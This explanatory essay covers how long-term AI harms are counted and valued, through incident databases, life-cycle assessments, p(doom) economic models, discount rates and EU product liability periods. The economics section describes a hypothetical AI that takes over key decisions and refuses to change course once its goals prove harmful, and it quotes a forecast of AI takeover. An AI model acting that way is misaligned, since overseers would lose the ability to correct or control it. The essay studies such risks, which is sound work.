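Several organisations keep public lists of harms involving AI. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports that members of the public submit. A typical entry needs an event, an identifiable AI system and somebody who noticed the connection between them. A collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian meets all three conditions on the day it happens.

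The Polish colonoscopies would meet almost none of them. After AI was introduced, each doctor performed about 34 unaided examinations in three months. The doctor would have found adenomas in roughly ten of those patients at the old detection rate and in seven or eight at the new one, a difference too small for any doctor to distinguish from bad luck. Detecting a fall of this size reliably, by standard statistical thresholds, would require about 820 examinations in each period, or six years of unaided work by one doctor at that pace. A patient with a missed adenoma has no way of knowing about it, and if cancer develops in 2032, nobody is likely to report it as an AI incident.

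These lists do sometimes include gradual harm, usually after an investigation. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system to select childcare benefit claims for checks. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Each family knew it was suffering but saw only its own case, and the scale of the scandal became widely known only years later.

Incident counts also don't measure the rate of harm. If the number of entries doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be paying more attention. A database with few entries about lost skills or loneliness is therefore little evidence that these harms are rare. For gradual harm, it is more useful to measure the same thing regularly, as hospitals do with detection rates, and to start before AI is introduced.

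### What a life-cycle assessment of a model counts

A life-cycle assessment may be one place to look for a record of lasting harm. Mistral AI commissioned an assessment of Mistral Large 2 from the consultancy Carbone 4, with support from the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The assessment covers server manufacturing and the electricity and water used to train and run the model. Its estimate for a single answer excludes the user's phone or computer.

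| Impact | Training and 18 months of use | One answer of 400 tokens (about 300 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over 100 years | 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | 1.14 grams |
| Water consumption | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 millilitres |
| Mineral depletion | 660 kg of antimony equivalent | 0.16 milligrams |

Mistral AI calls these figures a first approximation, partly because chip makers publish little about how their processors are made. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* reports 21 tonnes for the 574,564 processor-hours spent training Lucie 7B, a smaller French model. That total excludes all use of the finished model and any failed training runs, so the two totals are not comparable.

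None of the three rows depends on an answer's content. Advice to stop taking a necessary medicine has the same footprint as a correct answer of the same length, and the assessment leaves out any illness that follows.

Analysts are widening life-cycle assessment, but so far mainly to cover more environmental damage. *BIRDS* (2026) estimates how running language models affects biodiversity, again over 100 years by default. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* recommends including emissions from the activities that AI makes possible. An assessment would then include emissions from the extra oil that a company finds using a model, but would still omit harm to a patient who gets wrong information from the model.

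A model can even score better under this method the longer it stays in service. Fernandez and colleagues divide the one-off environmental impact of hardware, experiments and training among all the answers a model produces, then add the impact of producing each answer. If the one-off emissions are 10,000 tonnes and the model gives 10 billion answers, each answer carries 1 gram of them. If the model stays in service long enough to give 20 billion answers, each carries half a gram. The footprint per answer falls even if a fault in the model misleads people throughout those extra years.

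## Economic models of AI risk and the part the discount rate plays

A life-cycle assessment leaves out what an AI system does to people, but some economists have tried to put a value on it. They mostly study extreme outcomes, where AI makes everyone far richer or kills everyone, rather than gradual harms such as doctors losing their skills. They use models to compare total discounted well-being in two futures. In one, people do without advanced AI and the economy grows at its usual pace. In the other, AI speeds up growth but may cause human extinction.

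### Faster growth and the chance of extinction

A detailed comparison of this kind comes from Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) In their account, the outcome depends on whether four things happen:

1. Developers build AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
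2. This AI takes over the most important decisions.
3. Its goals conflict with human well-being from the start.
4. Its goals are right at first, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

If the probabilities are p₁ to p₄, then

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each probability in the formula is 50%, p(doom) is 19%. The last part of the formula allows for delayed extinction. For example, AI-driven growth might release a pollutant whose danger becomes clear only over time, and the AI might then refuse to change course.

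Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who decides whether to accept such an AI. Consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and at 5% to 40% with one, and their main example uses 30%. Extinction reduces well-being to zero. The discount rate in their model applies to well-being, so it is pure time preference and not the full rate from the Ramsey rule. They try values from 0.2% to 5%.

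If AI were certain to cause extinction after a known number of years, a planner with no pure time preference would always refuse it, because an endless future has infinite total value and a finite one does not. At 3% a year, all the years after the first century together have only about 5% of the total weight, so a planner might give them up for a large enough gain in the meantime. Assuming AI raises growth to 30%, the table shows the earliest date at which the planner would accept certain extinction and the largest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept. As in the Ramsey rule, η measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

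| Pure time preference | Certain extinction, η = 1 | Certain extinction, η = 1.5 | Immediate chance, η = 1 | Immediate chance, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years | 88% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 85 years | 613 years | 69% | 0.22% |
| 3% | 42 years | 196 years | 45% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 30 years | 118 years | 34% | 0.28% |

A high discount rate can encourage or discourage taking risks with AI. It makes late extinction easier to accept, but at an η of 1 it also makes the planner more cautious about an immediate gamble, because the deaths would happen now and most of the benefits of growth would come later.

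The value of η matters even more. If η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, so a long period of 30% growth can justify an enormous risk. If η is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. At 1.5, with 3% pure time preference, people are already so close to the ceiling that faster growth raises their total well-being by only about 0.28%, so the planner will give up at most that much to get it. This is equivalent to a 0.28% chance of losing everything now, or the certain loss of all years after year 196, which together have 0.28% of the weight.

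Growiec and Prettner prefer an η of 1.5, which fits most studies of how people behave, and conclude that AI would have to be almost perfectly safe. But their very low threshold for acceptable risk also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling on utility. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, apparently because the model measures consumption in dollars and sets the minimum at one dollar a year. With a minimum of $1,000, the same planner would accept about a 9% chance of immediate extinction, or certain extinction after about 81 years. The heads of several AI companies have mentioned a p(doom) of 10% to 25%, so this planner would still reject AI at those odds, but by a much smaller margin.

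### How much to spend on safety

If AI is coming anyway, a planner can still decide how much to pay to make it safe. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the discount rate greatly changes this amount when the danger is distant but has little effect when it is immediate. With an η of 1 and 30% growth, the planner would give up 92% of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction in 100 years if pure time preference is 3%, but only 27% if it is 5%. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87% at 3% and 81% at 5%.

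These sums are so large partly because the payment removes the danger completely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, allows for safety spending that may not work very well, and asks what people would pay just to protect their own lives. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In his main case:

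- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, ten years from now.
- Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Well-being loses about 1% of its weight with each year of delay.
- Future generations have no weight at all.

Even so, the best choice in Jones's model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of the simulations it was zero because the risk was tiny or the spending ineffective. Giving weight to as many future people as are alive today raises the original 15.8% to 29.5%.

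Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the chance of extinction, so the 15.8% figure is illustrative and shouldn't be read as a recommended budget. The conclusion still holds at a much higher discount rate. Repeating the main calculation at 7% a year instead of 1% gives about 9.6% of GDP, because the calculation assumes the danger is only ten years away.

The same calculation is much less useful for dangers several decades away. Jones's typical American is 40 and has another 40 years to live. A catastrophe in ten years would take 30 years of life from this person, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million, and to $5 million for a catastrophe in 20 years. By the same rule, the figure falls to zero for a catastrophe in 40 years, however low the discount rate. Many younger people would still be alive in 2066, and a model with people of different ages would count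 them. But a case for safety that gives later generations no weight becomes weaker as the danger moves further away.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that governments can justify more spending without appealing to the distant future, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They object that a prominent longtermist argument would have people reduce the risk of catastrophe even if this required extreme sacrifices from them, and that a democratic government cannot base its policy on such a demand.

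At EPA's value of $12 million per death prevented, reducing by 0.1 percentage points the chance that all of the roughly 340 million Americans die is worth about $4 trillion before discounting. At a 7% discount rate, it is worth $3.3 trillion if the catastrophe would come in three years and $270 billion if it would come in 40. Either sum would justify spending a great deal on safety research that achieved that reduction.

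### Launch now or wait?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a less cautious conclusion by counting the people whom AI might save. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

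(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A pure time preference of 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%, because the 40 expected years then count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as about 33.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. Waiting lowers the risk of a disastrous launch, but some people die of other causes in the meantime. These are some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

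| Initial risk, and how fast it falls | No discounting | 3% | 3%, and life becomes twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80%, falling 50% a year | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |

If AI only lengthens life, discounting favours waiting, because it removes most of the value of the extra centuries. If AI also makes life much better immediately, an impatient person has a reason to want it sooner. When safety improves quickly, as in the last row, discounting makes almost no difference.

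In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not on their own support any particular policy, and he deliberately leaves out future generations. Including them would usually favour waiting longer, because a ten-year delay would do them little harm, whereas extinction would prevent them from existing.

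### When AI growth raises the discount rate

These models value well-being directly, but most cost-benefit analyses discount money at a single rate. Rapid growth from AI can make that rate very high. With no pure time preference and an η of 1, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate equal to the economic growth rate. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the present value of a harm of 100 units in 30 years falls from 55 to about 6. At 30% growth, it is 0.04. A developer could argue that the more AI raises growth, the less anyone needs to spend on preventing its later harms.

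Discounting future harms because people will be richer makes sense for some harms. After 30 years of 10% growth, people would be 17 times as rich and could easily replace a damaged warehouse. But the worst harms from AI would probably occur in futures where that growth had failed, for instance because AI had caused a war or wrecked the systems people depend on.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI raises growth to 10% a year, and a 10% chance that it fails and leaves people no richer than today. Only the failure causes harm, of 100 units in year 30, so the expected harm is 10 units. Because the victims would be no richer than the people paying for prevention, the growth term is zero and the present value is also 10. Discounting at the 10% growth rate from the successful future would understate the present value as 0.6, and using the average growth rate of 9% would understate it as 0.8.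 If the failure also halved everyone's consumption, each unit would matter twice as much to the victims and the present value would be 20, equivalent to a discount rate of about −2.3%.

Preventing this kind of harm is a form of insurance, so the analyst should work out the growth rate in each possible future and apply it only to the harms in that future.

Even in the successful future, the growth term does not belong in the discount rate for injury and illness, and the British Treasury already omits it there. Growiec and Prettner also expect machines eventually to outcompete people for work, so someone who owned no shares in AI companies might receive little of the 10%.

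### What interest rates say about AI

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make people much richer or to cause human extinction. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

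Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average, though one would expect them to rise if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer.

Real interest rates are weak evidence about what AI will do. They also depend on government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks, and an investor who correctly predicts extinction can profit only by spending the money sooner. If expectations of extinction did raise the rate, it would be the wrong rate for valuing safety, because it would include the danger that the safeguard is meant to remove. For example, if a 3% yearly chance of extinction pushed the real interest rate from 2% to 5%, a benefit of 100 units in 30 years would be valued today at 23 units instead of 55.

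### AI's climate damage at four discount rates

One model prices a long-term harm from AI at several discount rates, although the harm is to the climate. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. They model an "ICT-like" future, in which AI has a modest effect on growth, as computers and the internet did, and another in which it has the effect of a new industrial revolution. If climate policy stays weak, AI adds 0.1 °C to warming by 2100 in the first future and 0.8 °C in the second, because it uses energy and because a larger economy emits more.

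They repeat the analysis with the discounting assumptions of Stern, Nordhaus, and the economists and philosophers surveyed by Drupp, Nesje and colleagues. The carbon costs below are for 2025 under the best climate policy. The last two columns show how much of AI's benefit the extra climate damage cancels if policy stays weak.

| Discounting assumptions | Cost per tonne of CO₂, modest AI | Cost per tonne of CO₂, revolutionary AI | Benefit lost, modest AI | Benefit lost, revolutionary AI |
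|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | $53 | $36 | 21% | 27% |
| Philosophers | $55 | $37 | 22% | 27% |
| Stern | $118 | $76 | 32% | 45% |
| Nordhaus | $40 | $29 | 17% | 18% |

Stern's assumptions make the carbon cost about three times as high as Nordhaus's do. They raise the total climate damage from modest AI even more, from 0.7% to 15% of consumption. But the share of AI's benefit that this damage cancels rises only from 17% to 32%, because most of the benefit also comes late, so a lower discount rate increases it too. Looking only at the damage would greatly exaggerate how much the discount rate matters to the decision.

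In this model, revolutionary AI causes much more warming but lowers the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025, partly because AI helps people adapt to climate change. Faster growth probably contributes too, since the Ramsey rule gives less weight to damage that falls on much richer people.

The estimate of climate damage affects the carbon cost even more than the discount rate does. With modest AI and the economists' discounting, two different damage estimates give carbon costs of $29 and $599. Ye and colleagues do not include danger from the AI itself, and there is far less evidence about the damage it could cause than about climate damage.

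### If the danger is close

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The discount rate makes little difference to the value of a harm that close, since a harm three years away keeps 94% of its weight at a discount rate of 2% a year and 82% at 7%.

Many forecasters expect slower change. Growiec and Prettner list predictions for the arrival of transformative AI ranging from 2027 to 2047, with the latest coming from a survey of AI researchers. They also cite a p(doom) of only 0.38% from "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. A harm in 2047 keeps 66% of its weight at a 2% discount rate and 24% at 7%, so the choice of rate matters more to someone who accepts the later date.

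Even then, the probability usually matters more. Suppose a pessimist expects a 20% chance of catastrophe in three years, and an optimist expects a 0.38% chance in 21 years. If the catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm, preventing it is worth:

| Forecast | At 2% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance in 3 years | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| 0.38% chance in 21 years | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% lowers the pessimist's value by 13% and the optimist's by 63%. Replacing the pessimist's forecast with the optimist's lowers the value by a factor of at least 75. Two people who disagree this much about the danger will therefore still disagree about how much to spend, even if they agree on a discount rate.

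A near-term risk of extinction reduces the expected size of later harms. If there is a 20% chance that nobody survives the next three years, the expected size of every harm after that falls by a fifth, whether it would occur in 2035 or 2066. This reduction should be applied once, not every year. A developer that added 7 percentage points to its discount rate to account for extinction risk would remove more than 90% of the weight of a harm 40 years away, even though it forecast an 80% chance that people would still be alive to suffer it.

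## How long the law holds AI developers responsible

Most product liability laws have an expiry period, after which a producer is no longer liable for a product, whether or not the harm has appeared. A developer may therefore expect its system to harm people in 2060 and still not expect to pay for it. For the company, the expiry period works as a temporal cut-off, however much society values the victims' health.

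A limitation period, by contrast, usually gives people a fixed time to sue after they learn of a harm. Someone who falls ill after 40 years can still meet that deadline, but an expiry period may have ended before they had any symptoms. This happened to Hans Moor, a Swiss mechanic who worked with asbestos until 1978 and learned in 2004 that he had mesothelioma. Swiss courts held that his claims had lapsed after ten years. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had denied him access to a court. Switzerland has since extended the period for personal injuries to 20 years, which would still have been too short for him.

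### Ten years, or 25 for slow injuries

For AI, the clearest rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). It treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on the developer's own computers. The maker of a defective product must pay for the harm even if the maker took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

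Victims have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to compensation also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury emerged too slowly for them to sue within ten.

The European Union justifies the ten-year period on the grounds that products age and safety standards rise. This is reasonable for a toaster that catches fire after 30 years, since it may have worn out. It is a weaker reason to reject a claim for an injury that began in the product's second year and took 30 years to appear, because the product was new when it caused the injury.

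The extension apparently covers injuries that are slow to appear, but not new injuries from a system that stays in use for decades. Suppose a hospital starts using an AI system in 2027 to set drug doses, and the doses are slightly too high. A patient who takes the drug in 2030 and develops kidney failure in 2045 can use the 25-year period. If another patient first receives the drug in 2045 and dies of an overdose that week, the relatives have no claim under the directive, because the ten-year period ended in 2037 and the injury was not slow to appear.

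Systems already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which has the ten-year period but no extension. If the hospital's system had gone on sale in November 2026, the patient with kidney failure would have lost the right to compensation in 2036.

### What restarts the clock

A new expiry period begins when someone substantially modifies a product and puts the modified version on the market or into service. For AI, this can happen through an update or the system's own continuous learning. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

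An ordinary security patch therefore leaves the original date in place, but an update that also lets the dosing system choose the drug would probably set a new one. The test gives developers a reason to list every conceivable change in the initial assessment, so they can later argue that they foresaw it.

Anyone who substantially modifies another company's model and sells the result becomes liable as its manufacturer. But the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption matters for late harm because the original developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The exemption may not protect a company that gives a model away to win customers. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, suspects that a free tool on a business's website would still count as commercial.

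A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For harm that appears slowly, this defence may matter as much as the expiry period. It is probably harder to use for a hosted model, because the relevant time includes the years in which the developer can still update the product. If researchers discover the flaw in 2035 and the developer still controls the system, it can hardly defend itself by showing that nobody could have found the flaw in 2027. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have kept the defence in their new laws or drafts, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out.

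### Slow harm that gets no extension

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. Personal injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so loneliness alone would not be enough. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability. The applicants whom a lending model wrongly rejected could not claim for the lost loans under this directive, whether in year one or year 20, though they might have a claim under discrimination law.

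Only personal injury qualifies for the 25 years. If a faulty AI program slowly corrupts a family's photo archive and they notice after 12 years, their claim has already expired. For the longer period, the EU cites medical evidence that symptoms are slow to emerge, which does not apply to photographs. Health is also more important than property, and owners can insure their property or copy it. These are good reasons to give injured people longer, but they do not explain why the family's claim should expire before they could have known of the loss.

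### National laws in December 2026

EU countries have to write the directive into their laws by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished by August (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its law on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects courts to have to work out when a software fault justifies compensation. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Until a late country acts, people harmed there generally have to rely on the old national law, which often left it unclear whether software was a product.

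The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some for harms that product liability leaves out. In October 2026 the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). But the AI Act regulates companies without giving injured people a right to damages. The withdrawn directive would have let each country set its own time limits, so reviving it would not by itself allow claims filed too late.

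Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that part of the current debate is about harm that occurs while companies are still testing a model. A maker can avoid product liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, so some test models may carry no liability, and the expiry period for them may never begin.

### Records that may disappear first

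A late claim also needs evidence. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. *Article 18* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the starting date for this requirement as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A high-risk system from March 2027 would precede both dates, so it would generally be exempt unless its design later changed significantly.

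For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, a non-EU developer's representative in Europe must keep the technical documents for ten years (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under the EU's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories also promise to keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after release (ETO AGORA).

So a patient with a valid claim in year 18 may find that the developer lawfully deleted the records eight years before. A court presumes a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence it has, but this will not help if the company no longer has any. The patient could still show that a defect is likely and ask the court to presume it because the case is too complex to prove. A prudent developer might keep its records anyway, since it would need them to prove that nobody could have discovered the flaw.

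### One system, two dates

In American states, a statute of repose ends liability for a product after a fixed period, which in Texas is 15 years from the sale. The Texas limit does not apply to a disease if the victim was exposed within those 15 years and the symptoms appeared only afterwards, no matter how much later. For this exception to cover harm from an AI system, a court would have to accept that the system is a product, which American courts have disagreed on, and that the victim's illness came from "exposure" to it.

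Suppose the dosing system goes on sale on 1 March 2027 and nobody substantially modifies it. The table shows whether the expiry period has ended when the harm appears. It also includes German fault-based claims, which the directive leaves intact. These can be brought up to 30 years after the careless act, which here is the release.

| Type of claim | Harm appears in 2045 | Harm appears in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
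| EU directive, slow illness from doses before March 2037 | Open until March 2052 | Expired in 2052 |
| EU directive, sudden overdose | Expired in 2037 | Expired in 2037 |
| EU directive, damage to property or private data | Expired in 2037 | Expired in 2037 |
| German law, injury through the developer's fault | Open until 2057 | Expired in 2057 |
| Texas, disease from exposure before March 2042 | Open | Open |
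| Texas, sudden overdose | Expired in 2042 | Expired in 2042 |

Even where a claim is open, victims normally have only three years from discovering the harm to sue under the directive, and two in Texas. If the developer substantially modified the system in March 2036 and the new version caused the harm, the EU periods would run until 2046 for an overdose and 2061 for a slow illness, so both claims would be open in 2045 and the illness claim would still be open in 2060.

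### Why a company may ignore harm that the law covers

The kidney patient of 2045 has a valid claim, but the developer may still give it little weight in 2027. Suppose the expected harm to such patients is 100 units. At a discount rate of 2%, preventing it is worth 70 units to society in 2027. A company that uses a 10% rate values the same liability at 18. If 4% of companies disappear each year without a successor to pay their debts, there is a 48% chance that the company or a successor will still exist in 2045, which reduces the value to about 9. If only a third of the patients can prove their case, it falls to 3. The company would therefore reject a safeguard that costs 5 units, even though it is worth 70 to society. For an illness that appears in 2060, the company's liability to EU claimants would be zero.

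Limited liability adds to the problem, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. A company with €10 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing €500 billion of harm creates an expected harm of €5 billion, but it can expect to pay only €100 million. A safeguard that reduced the possible harm to €100 billion would save it nothing, since either disaster would bankrupt it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and the asbestos bankruptcies are an example. The directive forbids legal caps on compensation, but bankruptcy limits compensation in much the same way.

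Insurance could fill the gap, but insurers may exclude the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, unlike the older policies that paid for asbestos claims. A developer with such a policy in 2027 would have no coverage for a lawsuit filed in 2045 unless an insurer were still willing to sell it a policy then.

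Developers have other reasons to care about late harm, including their reputation and their employees' consciences, so the calculation probably understates what some of them would spend. But it does show that little of the incentive comes from the courts.

### Proposed remedies

**Strict liability** means that a company pays for harm without proof of fault. The directive already imposes it for defective products, and some proposals would extend it to advanced AI even without a defect. The main objection in the case of late harm is that a bankrupt company cannot pay under any standard of liability. As a partial answer, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could award extra damages after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the developer pays while it still has money. But this works only if there is an early accident, and slow harm may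 not involve one.

**Compulsory insurance** would let victims collect even if the developer no longer existed, and premiums could reward safer designs. Many countries already require it for cars and nuclear plants. Insurers object that they cannot price a risk without a record of losses. Car insurers have data on thousands of accidents a year, but no such record exists for slow harm from AI. The law would also have to require policies that cover injuries from the insured year no matter when the claim is made, and insurers came to regret selling such policies after asbestos claims.

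**Funds paid in advance** would work like those for nuclear waste. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded by taxes, for victims when no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Such a fund could pay the kidney patient of 2060, whose claim against the developer has expired. It is hard to decide how much to collect. At a real return of 2%, a certain bill of €1 billion in 2060 requires €520 million in 2027. If the bill has a 10% chance of arriving, the expected cost is €52 million, and if the chance is 0.1%, it is €520,000. A flat levy would charge careful developers as much as careless ones, but varying the levy with risk would require estimates of each developer's risk, which nobody has.

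## Which assumptions of life-cycle valuation hold for AI

Nobody can yet estimate how much slow harm an AI system will cause, so people have looked for an older hazard as a guide. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, told a medical conference in 2019 that he thought of machine learning "kind of as asbestos". Pearson reports in *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare* that Zittrain expected it to turn up everywhere without anyone having deliberately installed it, and worried that people might regret its effects "after it's already too hard to get it all out".

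*Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) describes how people often use answers that work before they know why they work. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, for example, but nobody explained its effect until 1995. Machine learning produces far more such answers. Engineers then build a model into a larger system and forget about it, while its training data go out of date.

Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse* quotes the writer calling AI "the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society". In the lasting damage he describes, employers replace workers with AI, the AI companies later switch off unprofitable models, and by then nobody is left to do the work. That could happen even if the models work well, as long as somebody eventually withdraws them.

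*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (Bogen, 2026) compares AI with radiation and with PFAS, long-lasting chemicals found in products such as raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. Bogen expects some AI harms to build up similarly from small exposures, for example when a hiring system always ranks certain candidates a little lower. The Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025) draws the same comparison in an interview with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought PFAS manufacturers for nearly three decades.

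Bogen concedes that the comparison has limits, because developers keep releasing new models and a small change can make a model much more or less safe. By contrast, the number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable. Restricting a system that produces text also raises free-expression questions that restricting industrial chemicals does not.

These limits do little damage to her main argument, which is about how regulators should handle uncertain evidence. They matter more to someone who wants to put a value on a harm, because each step of that calculation assumes something about the hazard:

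| Assumption | Asbestos | Radioactive waste | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is identifiable at release | Yes, for most of the years of heavy use | Yes | For some faults |
| Its amount and decay can be modelled | Amount roughly, and the fibres do not decay | Yes | Partly for hosted systems, poorly for downloaded ones |
| Exposure relates stably to harm | Mostly | Yes at high doses, disputed at low ones | No |
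| The harm is small beside the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for catastrophes |
| Victims can be compensated | Some, often in part | Not in the distant future | Some, if the harm appears early |
| Removal is possible at a known cost | Usually, though it is expensive | Until workers seal the tunnels | Often for hosted systems, not for downloaded ones |

### Identifying and measuring the hazard

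Nuclear operators know what they are burying, and asbestos manufacturers had early warnings, but AI developers may have neither advantage. They can test for faults they already suspect, yet a system may pass every ordinary test and still have a serious weakness. Zittrain describes how students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed the pixels of a cat photo so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image software classified it as guacamole with full confidence. The software's high accuracy on normal photos had not revealed this weakness.

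Some harms appear only when systems interact. In 2011 two Amazon sellers were using simple pricing programs for the same biology book. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other at 127.059% of the first's, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. A used copy soon cost over $1.7 million, though testing either program alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

After identifying a fault, an analyst still has to estimate how many copies of it exist and how long they will last, which is especially hard for downloaded models. Software has no half-life, because it disappears only when someone decides to replace it. Banks still process trillions of dollars with programs in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach, because replacing them is expensive and risky. An analyst in 1970 who assumed a five-year half-life for these programs would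 have expected about one in 2,400 to be running today.

Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" of the places where society relies on machine-learning answers that nobody can explain. This record would help analysts by giving them something like a life-cycle inventory, though someone would have to update it for decades.

The relationship between exposure and harm is harder to establish. Bogen notes that different assumptions can change a risk estimate for low doses of radiation by orders of magnitude, but a millirem in 2066 will be the same as a millirem today. Suppose a study finds that 100 hours with an AI tutor lowers pupils' unaided test scores by 2%. If an update then makes the tutor explain its answers, another 100 hours might raise their scores. The study would still be correct about the old version, but nobody could use its result to predict harm in 40 years.

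People's behaviour changes too. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that laboratory tests can identify only the direct effects of AI, not those that appear once everyone adapts to it. For instance, AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but later help them by teaching each one individually. An analyst can account for such changes by measuring the effects repeatedly and using a wide range of estimates for later years.

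### Scale, compensation and removal

The Ramsey rule takes economic growth as given, so it suits harms too small to change that growth. Asbestos is one such harm, because even at the high estimate of 40,000 American deaths a year and EPA's value of $12 million per death, the annual loss is less than 2% of US GDP. Most faults in AI systems would cost far less. The assumption fails for a catastrophe that makes people much poorer, and the analyst then has to value each possible future separately.

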